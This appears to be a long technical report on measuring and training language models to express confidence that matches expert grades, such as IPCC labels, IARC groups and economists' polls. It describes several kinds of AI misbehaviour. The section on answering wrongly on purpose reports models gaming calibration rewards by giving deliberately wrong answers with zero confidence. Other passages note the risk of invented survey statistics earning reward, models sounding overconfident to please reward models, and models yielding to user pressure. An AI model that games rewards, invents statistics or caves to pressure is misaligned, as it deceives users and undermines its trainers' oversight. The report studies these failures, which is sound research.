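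These scores encourage a model to report the experts' share only if the prompt makes clear that this share is what it should estimate. The question should therefore be what percentage of economists would agree, not how confident the model is.

### Scoring grades that have an order

If the IPCC has high confidence in a finding, a model that answers "low" is further off than one that answers "medium", but accuracy counts both as equally wrong.

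*Weighted kappa* takes the order into account. The evaluator sets a penalty for each mistake, usually the number of steps between the two grades (linear weights) or the square of that number (quadratic weights). The model's average penalty is then compared with what it would get if it gave the same mix of answers in random order:

weighted kappa = 1 − (model's average penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

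Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. Suppose two models each grade 90 claims, 30 at each level, and get 20 right at each level. When they miss a "low" or "high" claim, the first model always answers "medium" and the second always picks the opposite extreme. On "medium" claims, both models split their mistakes evenly between "low" and "high".

| | Accuracy | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
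|---|---|---|---|
| Misses by one step | 67% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Misses by two steps where possible | 67% | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Galdran (2023) notes in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* that most work on medical image grading uses the quadratic version. This version has a serious drawback when scoring against expert opinion, because the model has to choose a single grade. If half the experts say "low" and half say "high", the model does best by answering "medium", which no expert chose, because its average penalty is then 1 instead of the 2 it would get for "low" or "high".

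#### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score avoids this by scoring a probability for every grade. It turns the grades into a series of yes-or-no questions and adds up the Brier scores. With three grades, the questions are whether the grade is low, and whether it is medium or lower. If the true grade is "high", the answer to both is no:

| Model's answer | Probability of "low" | Probability of "medium or lower" | Score |
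|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Many researchers, including Galdran, divide the total by the number of questions, so these scores become 0, ½ and 1. With only two grades there is one question, and *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) points out that the score is then the ordinary Brier score.

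A model can also spread its probability over several grades. Suppose the true grade is "high" and two models each give it 25%. One puts the remaining 75% on "medium" and scores 0.56, while the other puts it on "low" and scores 1.13. Under the Brier score for three separate labels, these forecasts would be equally bad.

The ranked probability score is strictly proper for the same reason as the Brier score. On each yes-or-no question, the best report is the share of experts at or below that grade, and those shares together determine the whole distribution. When experts split evenly between "low" and "high", a model that reports the split averages a score of 0.5, and one that is certain of "medium" averages 1.

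### Should near misses earn credit?

Many researchers score football forecasts with the ranked probability score, which gives credit for near misses, because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) argues against this credit because it doesn't help to find the forecast closest to the true probabilities, which he takes to be the aim. In two simulation experiments, the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual result, was better than the ranked probability score at identifying the right forecasts.

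Strictly proper scores all agree that the perfect forecast is best, but they can disagree about imperfect ones. Suppose 80% of experts grade the evidence "high", 20% "medium" and none "low":

| Forecast (low, medium, high) | Excess Brier score | Excess ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0%, 45%, 55% | 0.125 | 0.063 |

The first forecast is better on the Brier score and the second is better on the ranked probability score. The first predicts that some experts think the evidence is poor when none do, while the second overstates a doubt that some experts have. For someone who wants to know how far to trust a finding, the first mistake seems worse, so credit for near misses makes sense here. Wheatcroft's argument is also weaker for expert grades than for football, because a match has only one result, while a large panel's votes show most of the distribution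 at once.

A stronger objection is that the ranked probability score treats every step between neighbouring grades as the same size. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) notes that its penalty grows linearly with distance. Expert grades have no obvious spacing. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, the thresholds for "likely", "very likely" and "virtually certain" are 66%, 90% and 99%. The first step is larger in percentage points (24 against 9), but the second is larger in odds, which rise from about 2:1 to 9:1 to 99:1.

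An evaluator can fix this by giving some of the yes-or-no questions more weight. For example, the question that separates certain claims from probable ones could count three times as much as the others if that distinction matters most. The total stays strictly proper as long as every weight is positive. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing any results, then check whether other sensible weights would change which model scores best.

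Galdran objects instead that the score can favor a forecast that gives the true grade a lower probability. If the true grade is "medium", for example, a forecast of 30%, 40% and 30% beats one of 45%, 50% and 5%. Galdran's alternative adds up the absolute errors on the yes-or-no questions and squares the total, which reverses this ranking.

This change would be a mistake for expert grades, because the new score isn't proper. Suppose experts split 30%, 40% and 30%. On Galdran's version, where lower is better, a model that reports the split averages 0.186, while an overconfident model that is certain of "medium" does better, with 0.15. On the ordinary ranked probability score, divided by the number of questions, the model that reports the split scores better, by 0.21 to 0.30.

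Galdran also tested the scores on heart ultrasounds and photographs of retinas. Removing the predictions with the worst ranked probability scores improved the weighted kappa of the rest faster than removing those with the worst Brier scores, and the new version of the ranked probability score did slightly better. But weighted kappa penalises mistakes more the further they are from the correct grade, so this test favours scores that do the same.

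### Why "contested" needs a second report

A model's output has to include both which way the experts lean and how divided they are, because "contested" isn't a point on an ordered scale.

A forecast of the whole distribution gives both the balance of opinion and the amount of disagreement. The evaluator could ask the model how many out of 100 economists would agree with a statement, disagree or be uncertain, then score all three numbers against the votes. In the Clark Center's poll on a $9 minimum wage, about a third of the panel agreed and about a third disagreed, so two economists picked at random would take opposite sides about 22% of the time. On an obscure question, 90% might be uncertain, with 5% on each side, so two random economists would take opposite sides only 0.5% of the time. A model that reported only the balance of opinion would give both questions the same answer, because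 the two sides are about equal in each.

An evaluator who scores the distribution also doesn't have to decide how large a minority makes a question contested. If the cut-off were 25%, a model that predicted 24% dissent when the true figure was 26% would get the category wrong, though its forecast was off by only two percentage points.

If the experts gave probabilities instead of votes, the evaluator can ask the model to predict how many of 100 experts would fall in each of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Suppose half the experts say 5% and half say 95%. A model that puts everyone in the middle range gets the average right, but its ranked probability score is 1, while a model that puts half the experts in the lowest range and half in the highest scores 0.

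Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that researchers sometimes read the same probabilities as a model's confidence and sometimes as a prediction of how people will label an item. Even a full distribution doesn't settle which reading is right. If a model divides its probability evenly among the labels, it may be predicting that people are evenly split, or it may have no information about the item. Baan and colleagues recommend using the distribution for people's views and a separate estimate for the chance that the model is wrong.

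For expert opinion, the evaluator could ask the model how likely its forecast is to be within 10 percentage points of the panel's vote. The forecast is either within that range or not, so an ordinary Brier score works. A model that knows the minimum-wage debate well should confidently predict a split, while one that is guessing might predict the same split but should report low confidence.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, compared the full distribution of people's labels with those of four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each of 2,000 Reddit comments, three to five people had each chosen from 28 labels, such as "gratitude" or "annoyance". The researchers asked each model to label each comment 40 times and treated the shares of its answers as its distribution.

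The models' distributions were far from the annotators', with an average divergence between 0.45 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A version of RoBERTa trained on the same collection of comments had a divergence of 0.30. The correlation between the entropy of a model's answers and the entropy of the votes was between 0.20 and 0.24 for the four language models and 0.47 for RoBERTa.

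Three to five people can't give a reliable distribution over 28 labels, so even a perfect forecaster would have shown some divergence. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because the language models' divergence was at least 0.31 even on comments where all the annotators agreed. But the researchers never asked the models to predict how people would vote, and a model that gives the same label 40 times might still predict that others would choose differently. The annotators weren't experts either, and the experiment would be worth repeating with economists' votes and a direct request for a forecast.

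### Small panels

A small panel's votes are a noisy estimate of what the field thinks. If the evaluator scores a forecast against the share of n experts who say yes, the average squared error is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p) ÷ n

The best report is still p, the share in the whole field. Noise raises every model's expected error by the same amount, so it doesn't favour any model in the long run. With five experts and a field split 60–40, even a perfect forecast has an average error of 0.048. The evaluator can estimate the error due to noise and subtract it. The estimate is the panel's share of yes votes times its share of no votes, divided by one less than the number of experts.

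On a single claim, however, noise can easily reverse the result. If the field splits 60–40 and the panel has five members, there is a 34% chance that at least four members will say yes. A report of 95% is then closer to the panel's vote than a report of 60%. An evaluator with small panels therefore needs many claims for the better model to reliably score higher.

Baan and colleagues' measures work less well with small panels. Their distribution error, which they describe as a proper scoring rule, is proper only if the votes give the true shares. With few votes, it has the same flaw as absolute error. Suppose 90% of a field accepts a claim. Five experts will all accept it 59% of the time, so a model gets its lowest average distribution error by reporting 100%, whereas it would get its lowest average squared error by reporting 90%.

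The entropy measure has a different bias, because small panels tend to show less disagreement than the field. A field split 80–20 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, but panels of five drawn from it average 0.55. A model that predicts the field's split exactly will therefore seem too uncertain. Baan and colleagues had 100 votes per item, which makes both problems minor, but expert panels are rarely that large.

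### Answers that ignore the question

If 70 of 100 claims in a test are contested, 20 are probable and 10 are certain, a model that always answers "contested" is right 70% of the time. A model that gets 65% of each category right has lower overall accuracy, although it is far more useful. Averaging accuracy across the three categories solves this, because the first model then scores 33% and the second 65%. Kappa also gives a score of 0 to any model that always gives the same answer.

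The same trick can also produce a perfect ECE. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulates questions of varying difficulty, with half the answers right overall. A method that always reported 50% confidence had an ECE of 0.00, but its Brier score was 0.25 and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

For expert opinion, the evaluator should compare each model with a constant forecast equal to the average share of experts who accept a claim. In the table's test, experts split 60–40 in favor of 70 claims and unanimously accept the other 30, so the average share is 72%. The ECE uses labels drawn from the experts and leaves out chance variation.

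| Report | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' share on each claim | 0 | 0.168 | 1 |
| 70% on split claims, 90% on unanimous ones | 0.10 | 0.178 | 0.70 |
| Always 72% | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.22 | 0.250 | −1.4 |
| Always 95% | 0.23 | 0.255 | −1.6 |

ECE gives the same score to the constant 72% and to a perfect description of the experts, and it ranks both above the second model, whose answers give a lot of information about which claims are disputed. The Brier score ranks all three correctly.

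The last column is a *skill score*, which rates each model on a scale where the constant forecast scores 0 and the best possible forecast scores 1. It is easier to read than the raw Brier scores, which all lie between 0.168 and 0.255. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. The evaluator should therefore rank models by the raw score and use the skill score only to present the results.

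A constant answer can still do well within one category. On the 70 split claims, always reporting 50% gives an average error of 0.25, barely above the minimum of 0.24. On the unanimous claims, the error is also 0.25, but the minimum is 0. A test made up only of disputed claims would therefore make the constant answer look almost perfect, whereas separate results for each category would show how poorly it does on the unanimous claims.

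A harder baseline to beat gives every claim the average split of opinion for its subject. Xia and colleagues simulated a similar method, whose confidence reflected how hard each question was but was the same for right and wrong answers to that question. It looked good on both measures, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A model could similarly treat all of economics as disputed and all of physics as settled. It would then describe economists as divided over rent control, although most of them think it reduces the supply of housing. Only a comparison with the subject averages would show that the model wasn't distinguishing between claims within a subject.

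## How can a model be trained to match expert grades?

Developers can improve a model's calibration with the same scores that evaluators use to measure it. Some methods leave the model unchanged and correct the confidence numbers it reports or the hedges in its replies. Others retrain the model, either on examples of good answers or by rewarding good ones. Nearly all published tests use correct answers or ordinary annotators' votes as the target, so applying these methods to expert grades is mostly extrapolation.

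### Correcting the numbers afterwards

*Post-hoc recalibration* fits a small correction to a model's confidence, using held-out examples. A common version is *temperature scaling*. A classifier computes a score for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number, T:

probability of label k = exp(z_k ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(z_j ÷ T) over all labels j

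where z_k is the score for label k. If a classifier gives 88% to one of two labels, a T of 2 lowers that to 73% and a T of 0.62 raises it to 96%. The classifier's first choice stays the same.

Developers usually pick the T that best fits the majority labels. Tao and colleagues built a toy example to show how this can backfire. They generated points in three clusters. In the two outer clusters, all annotators agree on the label. In the middle one, 70% choose one label and 30% choose another, so every point there has the same majority label. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels and then corrected its confidence in three ways:

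| Correction | ECE against majority labels | ECE against annotators' votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

(Platt scaling adjusts each label's score separately, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the average accuracy of answers given at similar confidence.)

All three corrections made the network worse at describing the annotators, although a developer who checked only the majority labels would think they had worked. Temperature scaling chose a T of 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. A network that is 100% confident about the middle cluster is off by 30 points there, which alone produces an overall error of 10% if the clusters are equally large. So after temperature scaling, the network was almost as overconfident as it could be.

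The majority labels cause this. When the network gives the majority label the highest probability, a lower T fits that label better, and only the network's mistakes stop T from falling further. Tao and colleagues instead choose T to minimise the logarithmic score against all the votes. An item on which annotators split 70–30 then moves the network's confidence towards 70% instead of 100%.

They then tried the idea on ChaosNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with 100 votes each. They fitted the corrections on half of 3,113 pairs and tested them on the other half. These are the results for a large version of RoBERTa:

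| Correction | Fitted to | ECE against votes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.79% | 0.650 |
| Temperature scaling | Majority labels | 10.55% | 0.537 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Majority labels | 11.55% | 0.535 |
| Temperature scaling | All votes | 3.22% | 0.520 |
| Temperature scaling | One vote per pair | 2.82% | 0.519 |
| Dirichlet calibration | All votes | 2.57% | 0.510 |
| Isotonic regression | All votes | 2.65% | 0.549 |

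Dirichlet calibration recombines the scores of all the labels, so it is much more flexible than a single temperature. The extra flexibility didn't reduce the ECE when the target was the majority label. Changing the target to the votes cut the ECE by more than two-thirds, even with a single temperature.

The Brier scores are less favorable. Isotonic regression, which refits the curve from reported to actual confidence, had one of the lowest calibration errors but a worse Brier score than ordinary temperature scaling. Ordinary temperature scaling also accounted for most of the improvement in Brier score, from 0.650 to 0.537. Fitting to the votes mainly corrected the model's average overconfidence. It did much less to identify which pairs people disagree about, which a single temperature can barely do.

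#### One vote per item

A single randomly chosen vote per item worked about as well as all 100, which is useful for anyone with a small budget. The result was similar on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 votes each, where the error was 1.53% with one vote per photograph and 1.51% with all of them. The difference was at most 0.6 percentage points across the eight combinations of dataset and model that Tao and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 photographs were enough to fit the correction.

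A developer could fit a temperature with 250 claims and one expert for each, as long as the experts are a random sample of the field. One economist's vote on one claim is weak evidence of how the field divides, but the temperature is a single number, and the errors average out over hundreds of claims. If the same expert labels every claim, the temperature will fit that expert's views rather than the field's. One vote per claim also can't identify the contested claims, so testing the result still requires a panel of experts for each claim.

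Tao and colleagues also propose a version that needs only majority labels. It takes the model's average shortfall from 100% confidence in those labels as the typical level of disagreement, and spreads that much probability evenly over the labels. On ChaosNLI this reduced RoBERTa's error from 10.55% to 4.16%. But the method relies on the model's doubt being about as large as the annotators' disagreement. For one skin lesion model, it gave a T of 3.98, while fitting to the votes gave 2.68, and the error barely fell.

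#### From classifiers to language models

All of these tests used classifiers that choose from a short list of labels, and the votes on ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H came from ordinary annotators. The researchers had no individual dermatologists' votes for two sets of skin images, so they simulated them. Each simulated dermatologist had a 73% chance of recognising a melanoma and a 14% chance of calling it a mole, however clear the image was. A correction could do well on this data by learning one level of doubt for each disease, which would not be enough for real images.

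A developer could apply the same idea to a chatbot by collecting claims with expert votes, asking the model what share of experts accept each claim, and fitting a curve that maps its answers to the votes. The result is limited by how well the model can tell claims apart. Suppose a model reports 95% both for claims that 99% of experts accept and for claims that 55% accept, in equal numbers. A correction based only on the reported number will change both to 77%. The ECE will fall to almost 0, but the model will be 22 points too low on the settled claims and 22 points too high on the disputed ones.

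Tao and colleagues contrast their method with Khurana and colleagues' Crowd-Calibrator, which uses disagreement among annotators to decide when a classifier should abstain. Abstaining suits a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, but not a chatbot that has to describe disputes.

### Rewriting the hedges

People mostly read a chatbot's words, so the correction has to reach the wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a way to do this without retraining the model:

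1. Estimate the model's confidence in its answer, for example from how many of 20 sampled answers have the same meaning.
2. Correct this number with a curve fitted to questions whose answers are known.
3. Look up five hedges that sound about as confident as the corrected number.
4. Give the answer and the hedges to another model, which rewrites the answer.

If the corrected confidence is 60%, "The bridge opened in 1894" might become "The bridge probably opened in 1894". The list also records how closely raters agree on what each hedge means, so the method can select a phrase that most readers will interpret the same way.

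The researchers tested five open models. When they estimated confidence from sampled answers, the calibration error of the wording fell by 50% on exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions that invite common misconceptions. The method worked less well when they gave the rewriting model the corrected confidence without a list of hedges, which suggests that models are not very good at choosing a hedge to fit a number.

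These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the three small models that rated the hedges for the list also rated the rewritten answers. If all three misrated a hedge in the same way, the method would choose it wrongly and still score well. The researchers compared the models' ratings with human judgements, which reduces but doesn't eliminate this concern.

A developer could use expert grades by fitting the curve in step 2 to expert votes instead of correct answers. The hedges are a bigger obstacle because they can show that a view is uncertain but not that experts dispute it. For example, the rewriting model can change "a higher minimum wage destroys jobs" to "may destroy jobs", but a good rewrite would have to add the opposing view and the reasons for it, which the original answer doesn't contain. Such a rewrite might also do badly on the paper's check that rewriting preserves an answer's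 meaning.

### Fine-tuning on examples

In supervised fine-tuning, developers write or collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. In 2022, Lin and colleagues used this method to train GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. Nobody can observe the right confidence for a single answer, so they used GPT-3's accuracy on questions of the same type as the target. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type right, the training examples for that type gave 30% as the confidence.

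Later researchers estimated the target in other ways, such as by measuring agreement among sampled answers. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) object in *Rewarding Doubt* that a model trained this way can only be as well calibrated as the estimates it learns from.

Their objection is much weaker for expert grades, because developers can see what share of a panel accepts a claim. They don't have to infer it from the model's behaviour, as they do with the probability that a model's answer is correct. If the panel is small, though, the share is a noisy measure of the field's opinion.

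A developer could turn expert votes into training examples in two ways. The first is to make each vote a separate example, so that the same question appears 60 times with the answer "agree" and 40 times with "disagree". Ordinary fine-tuning optimises the logarithmic score of the training text, so the ideal model would give "agree" a probability of 60%. But a user who asks once would see only "agree" or "disagree", not how the experts were split. For a chatbot, it is better to write a single example that describes the split and gives the main reason on each side.

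Training on votes seems to improve calibration. Tao and colleagues cite a study by Collins and colleagues in which image classifiers were better calibrated after training on each annotator's own probabilities than after training on majority labels. RoBERTa's smaller errors on the Reddit comments after training on that collection also suggest this. The closest test for expert grades is the classifier trained on IPCC sentences, which learned to predict a label but not to answer a user's question.

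### Rewarding calibrated answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses or reward the model for expressing doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a confidence q as well as an answer, and subtract the Brier score:

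reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. An answer with a probability p of being correct earns the most, on average, when the model reports q = p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained with the combined reward on 20,000 questions that require facts from two documents. Some of the documents were removed so that many questions had no clear answer. On new questions of this kind, the model's accuracy was 62.1% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct. On six other sets of questions, training for correctness alone raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward lowered it to 0.21. That is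 still a large error, so good calibration learned on one kind of question transfers only partly to others.

#### Answering wrongly on purpose

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters a great deal. With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small models with several rewards to see whether this happens. The table shows one model's accuracy on a version of the same two-document questions:

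| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the Brier score counts double, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative if p is below 50%, so on hard questions the model does better by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. Models did give such answers, and their accuracy fell most in relative terms on hard questions.

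Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. The gains from confidence must be large enough on correct answers, relative to wrong ones, that a better chance of being correct never lowers the best available reward. In their tests, rewards that meet this condition mostly kept accuracy close to that of training for correctness alone. The one exception had the right optimum but was still hard to train with. Training with this reward, a mixture of the Brier and logarithmic scores, gave 33% accuracy on easy problems from a mathematics dataset, compared with 53% for correctness alone.

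Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent deliberate wrong answers in a simpler way. Their model gives an answer, which is then fixed, and training affects only the confidence it states afterward. For confidence q, the reward is log q if the answer is correct and log(1 − q) if it is wrong, with limits that keep it finite. On trivia questions, the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions it had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, ECE didn't improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

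#### Rewarding consistency with the model's own beliefs

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward a model for stating confidence that matches its intrinsic confidence, which they estimate from how much its sampled answers agree. They also ask the model to predict how close this match will be. Among answers with a better-than-average match, training gives extra weight to those where the prediction was accurate.

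The average score over ten datasets, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for a Llama model and from 0.54 to 0.83 for a Qwen model. Without the extra weighting, the Llama model reached 0.77 and the Qwen model got slightly worse. A separate model then turned the numbers into hedges with almost no loss. Supervised fine-tuning on hedged answers reached 0.66 and 0.67, and the Qwen model's accuracy dropped from 55% to 38%.

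This target is wrong for contested questions. If a model takes the same side of the minimum-wage debate every time, its intrinsic confidence is near 100%, and the main part of the reward is highest when it states that side with full confidence. Liu and colleagues' method could help once a model describes disputes correctly, because the model would then learn to say how sure it is of its description.

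### Putting experts into the reward

None of these studies used expert grades in the reward, but it is easy to work out what would change. Take a claim that 60 of 100 economists accept, and use Damani and colleagues' reward. The answer key can be the majority label or the vote of an economist chosen at random each time:

| Model's answer | Average reward, majority label | Average reward, random economist |
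|---|---|---|
| "Yes", 95% confident | 0.998 | 0.238 |
| "Yes", 60% confident | 0.840 | 0.360 |
| "No", 40% confident | −0.160 | 0.160 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model towards certainty on a disputed claim. If each label comes from a randomly chosen economist instead, the best answer is "yes" at 60%, the share of economists who agree. This is better, but the model still takes a side, and a user would probably read 60% as the chance that the claim is true.

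Contested questions can also increase the reward for deliberately wrong answers relative to honest ones. If 40% of economists agree, 35% disagree and 25% are uncertain, no answer will match a randomly chosen economist more than 40% of the time. In training, such a question is indistinguishable from one that is too hard for the model. If the Brier score counts double, an honest "agree" with 40% confidence earns −0.08 on average, while an answer that no economist would give, with 0% confidence, earns 0. A badly balanced reward would thus teach the model to stop answering the questions where it should describe a dispute.

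A better design rewards the model for forecasting how the whole panel votes on a given claim. Because the claim is given, the model can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer, and the reward doesn't need a separate term for correctness. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' set-up is close to this design. A developer would replace the model's own answer with a claim from an expert poll, and replace the correctness check with an economist's vote.

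When all the votes are available, it is better to train on the vote shares than on one randomly drawn vote at a time. With the Brier score, both methods have the same best forecast, but using the shares makes the rewards less noisy. The noise could matter because GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, causes overconfidence when outcomes are random, according to a 2025 paper by Bereket and Leskovec that Tan and colleagues cite.

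A published grade such as the IPCC's "high confidence" is a single label, without the individual experts' votes. A reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise would teach the model to name the most likely grade without reporting its uncertainty. The ranked probability score avoids this by scoring the probabilities the model assigns across all the grades.

A model that gives accurate numerical forecasts may still convey the wrong level of agreement in prose. To train the wording too, a developer could show each reply to a second model, ask it how many economists it now thinks agree, and score its estimate against the votes. The second model would need to judge the reply and ignore its own views on the minimum wage. LACIE, an earlier method that Bani-Harouni and colleagues compare with theirs, similarly uses a simulated listener to train how a model expresses confidence. The developer would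 also have to watch for invented statistics, since "A survey found that 62% of economists agree" would earn a high reward if the true share were 60%, even if no such survey existed.

### How much has been tested with experts?

For the studies described here, the answer is very little:

| Method | Target in the tests | Tested on expert grades? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration on votes | Ordinary annotators' votes; simulated dermatologists | Only in simulation |
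| Rewriting hedges | Correct answers; the model's own consistency | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model's accuracy; annotators' votes; IPCC labels | Only to name the IPCC's label |
| Reinforcement learning | Correct answers; the model's own consistency | No |

The mathematics of the scores also applies to expert grades. It is much less certain that a model can learn from the existing graded examples which claims are contested, and then describe disputes on subjects it hasn't trained on. The reinforcement learning studies also used small models, with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

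### How training can go wrong

A model that learns to hedge on disputed questions may start hedging on settled ones. If most of the training claims are contested, "experts disagree" is a good guess for any claim. Even simple recalibration can add too much doubt. When Tao and colleagues assumed 10% doubt for every photograph in CIFAR-10H, one model's calibration error rose from 3.9% to 7.4%.

IPCC sentences are an especially risky source of training examples, because authors often leave the confidence label off their firmest findings. A model trained only on labelled sentences would get few examples where the right answer is a plain statement of fact. Developers should add claims that nobody in the field disputes, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer, and measure the model's confidence on these separately. A better average score does not make up for a drop in confidence on these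 claims after training.

Models can also learn the style of graded text instead of the strength of the evidence. Wording alone predicted many of the grades in both the IPCC sentences and the medical claims, so fine-tuning on these data would reward models for relying on style. A developer could test for this by rewriting settled claims in hesitant language and disputed claims in confident language, then checking whether the model's grades change. Testing the model on subjects left out of its training data would show whether it has only learned to grade by subject, for example by treating economics as disputed and physics as settled.

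The supply of graded claims is small. The Clark Center's polls cover 885 statements, IARC's list has about 1,050 agents, and CLIMATEX has 8,094 sentences, whereas Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions. Liu and colleagues used only 2,000, but they took their target from the model's own samples, which required no expert time. Several hundred claims are plenty for fitting one temperature, and probably for Dirichlet calibration, which has 30 parameters for a poll with five answers. But they are unlikely to teach a large model much about how opinion divides within fields, and the model could memorise them.

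When expert votes are scarce, a developer can train the model on questions with answer keys first and use the votes only for a final correction. Calibration learned on one set of questions doesn't always carry over to another, as the results on common-sense questions show, so the developer would still need to keep some expert-graded claims for testing.

Preference training may then undo this training. In this stage, developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report a 2024 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. A chatbot trained on these scores learns to sound sure. On a contested question, "economists agree that it costs jobs" could score higher than an accurate account of the dispute, although the finding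 concerned stated confidence, not descriptions of disagreement.

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to train reward models that favour confidence only when the answer is correct. Neither made much difference in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trivia test, where the errors were 0.326 and 0.361, compared with 0.346 without the extra training. Even if such a method worked, it would need an answer key, which contested questions lack. Developers could show the experts' votes to the people who compare answers, so that they can see which answer describes the field correctly. Developers could also calibrate the model after preference training, then test the finished model again on settled and contested questions.

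## When should a model's confidence depart from the experts' grade?

A model that learned to match expert grades perfectly would repeat every mistake in them. But letting its confidence depart from the grades helps only if the model can identify which ones are wrong.

### Reasons to defer

A panel usually has more information than the model. According to IARC's *Questions and Answers* (2024), 29 experts from 13 countries met in Lyon for eight days in June 2024 to judge whether talc and acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, cause cancer. A model usually has only what it retained from the literature in training and any search results. Without search, models matched the IPCC's confidence labels less than half the time, and they missed flaws in medical trials that reviewers had noticed.

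Most grades are reasonable, so a model that often departs from them will mostly be wrong. Suppose 10% of a panel's grades are wrong, and a model departs from 60% of the wrong grades and 20% of the right ones. Out of 100 grades, it will depart from 6 wrong ones and 18 right ones, so three out of four departures make the answer worse. If it departed from only 5% of the right grades, slightly more than half of its departures would be improvements.

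Departures are also hard to audit. Anyone can look up an IPCC grade and read how the authors reached it. If a model gives the same finding a 70% probability, a user can't easily tell whether the number comes from a new study, a poorly remembered blog post or a bias from training. The model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the number. A model allowed to depart from a grade may also do so only because a user pressured it, as some small models did.

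### Reasons to depart

Grades can be very old. IARC's *List of Classifications* (2019) still placed aniline, a chemical used to make dyes, in Group 3 based on a 1987 evaluation. IARC moved it to Group 2A after a meeting in 2020. In the years between, a model trained on the newer research could have had good reason to depart from the list. IARC also revised its grading rules ten times between 1977 and 2019, so two agents in the same group may have been graded by different standards.

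Expert panels can be unrepresentative. The Clark Center's panel, for example, draws heavily on a few American universities. Specialists who write guidelines may also favour the treatments they provide.

Agreement among experts is much weaker evidence when they rely on the same sources. Suppose five experts independently reach the same yes-or-no verdict, each with a 70% chance of being right. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the verdict is nearly 99% likely to be right. If all five are instead repeating the conclusion of one trial that has a 70% chance of being right, the verdict is still only 70% likely to be right. A model that knows where the experts got their information could tell these cases apart, even though the vote is unanimous in both.

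### Do high grades hold up?

Nobody can observe the true effect of a treatment, so researchers check whether later studies change the estimate. Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, compared 150 Cochrane reviews with their updated versions. They counted how often the main result kept both its direction and its statistical significance:

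| GRADE certainty in the original review | Reviews | Result unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty results were clearly more stable than the rest. The other three grades were hard to distinguish by stability, and "very low" results were more stable than "low" ones, though with so few reviews this could be chance. Stability fell more consistently with the number of serious problems that reviewers had noted in the evidence. Results were unchanged in 93% of reviews with no serious problems, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. The reasons behind a grade may therefore be more useful to a model than the grade itself.

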